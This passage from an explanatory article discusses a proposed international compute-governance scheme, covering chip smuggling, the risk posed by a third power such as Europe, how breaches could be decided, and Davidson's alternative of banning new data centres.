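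Some chips would remain outside the scheme. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that countries could declare. In a case worked through for the plan, China hides a project with smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, but it progresses too slowly to overtake the open projects for at least a couple of years. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks 1 per cent of the world's compute could produce superintelligence in two years should be even more worried about the other 99 per cent. By the planning project's rule of thumb, all of the compute together would need about a month to produce it.

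That reply holds only while the open projects are running. If compute grew a hundredfold by 2033, 1 per cent of it would equal the world's stock from before the deal. Once the two sides had destroyed the new data centres, a state that had secretly gathered that 1 per cent would have about as many chips as all countries had in storage. Smuggling could also prevent an agreement, because a government that doesn't know where its own chips are can't prove that it is complying.

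A third power would complicate the scheme further. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then disable only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to disable the rest.

Other critics complain that the plan details how countries could destroy each other's compute but offers no procedure for deciding what counts as a breach. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops AI able to learn on the job, a method that might make existing safety techniques fail. If the Chinese regulator approved it and the US government objected, the two governments would argue and threaten each other until one gave way. The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but thought even this loose arrangement was better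 than none.

A procedure modeled on snapback could forbid a disputed method after 30 days unless both governments agreed to allow it. The objecting government would not have to threaten anything, and the other would know exactly when it was in breach. But each government would then have a veto over the other's AI research, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid, and either might use it to hold back a competitor.

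Davidson would rather begin by banning new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. The countries could add hardware later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. Kokotajlo thinks this is a reasonable alternative, but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that safer kinds of AI may need more compute. A treaty that capped each member's stock of chips would at least stop $H$ from growing so large that neither side dared to use the switch.
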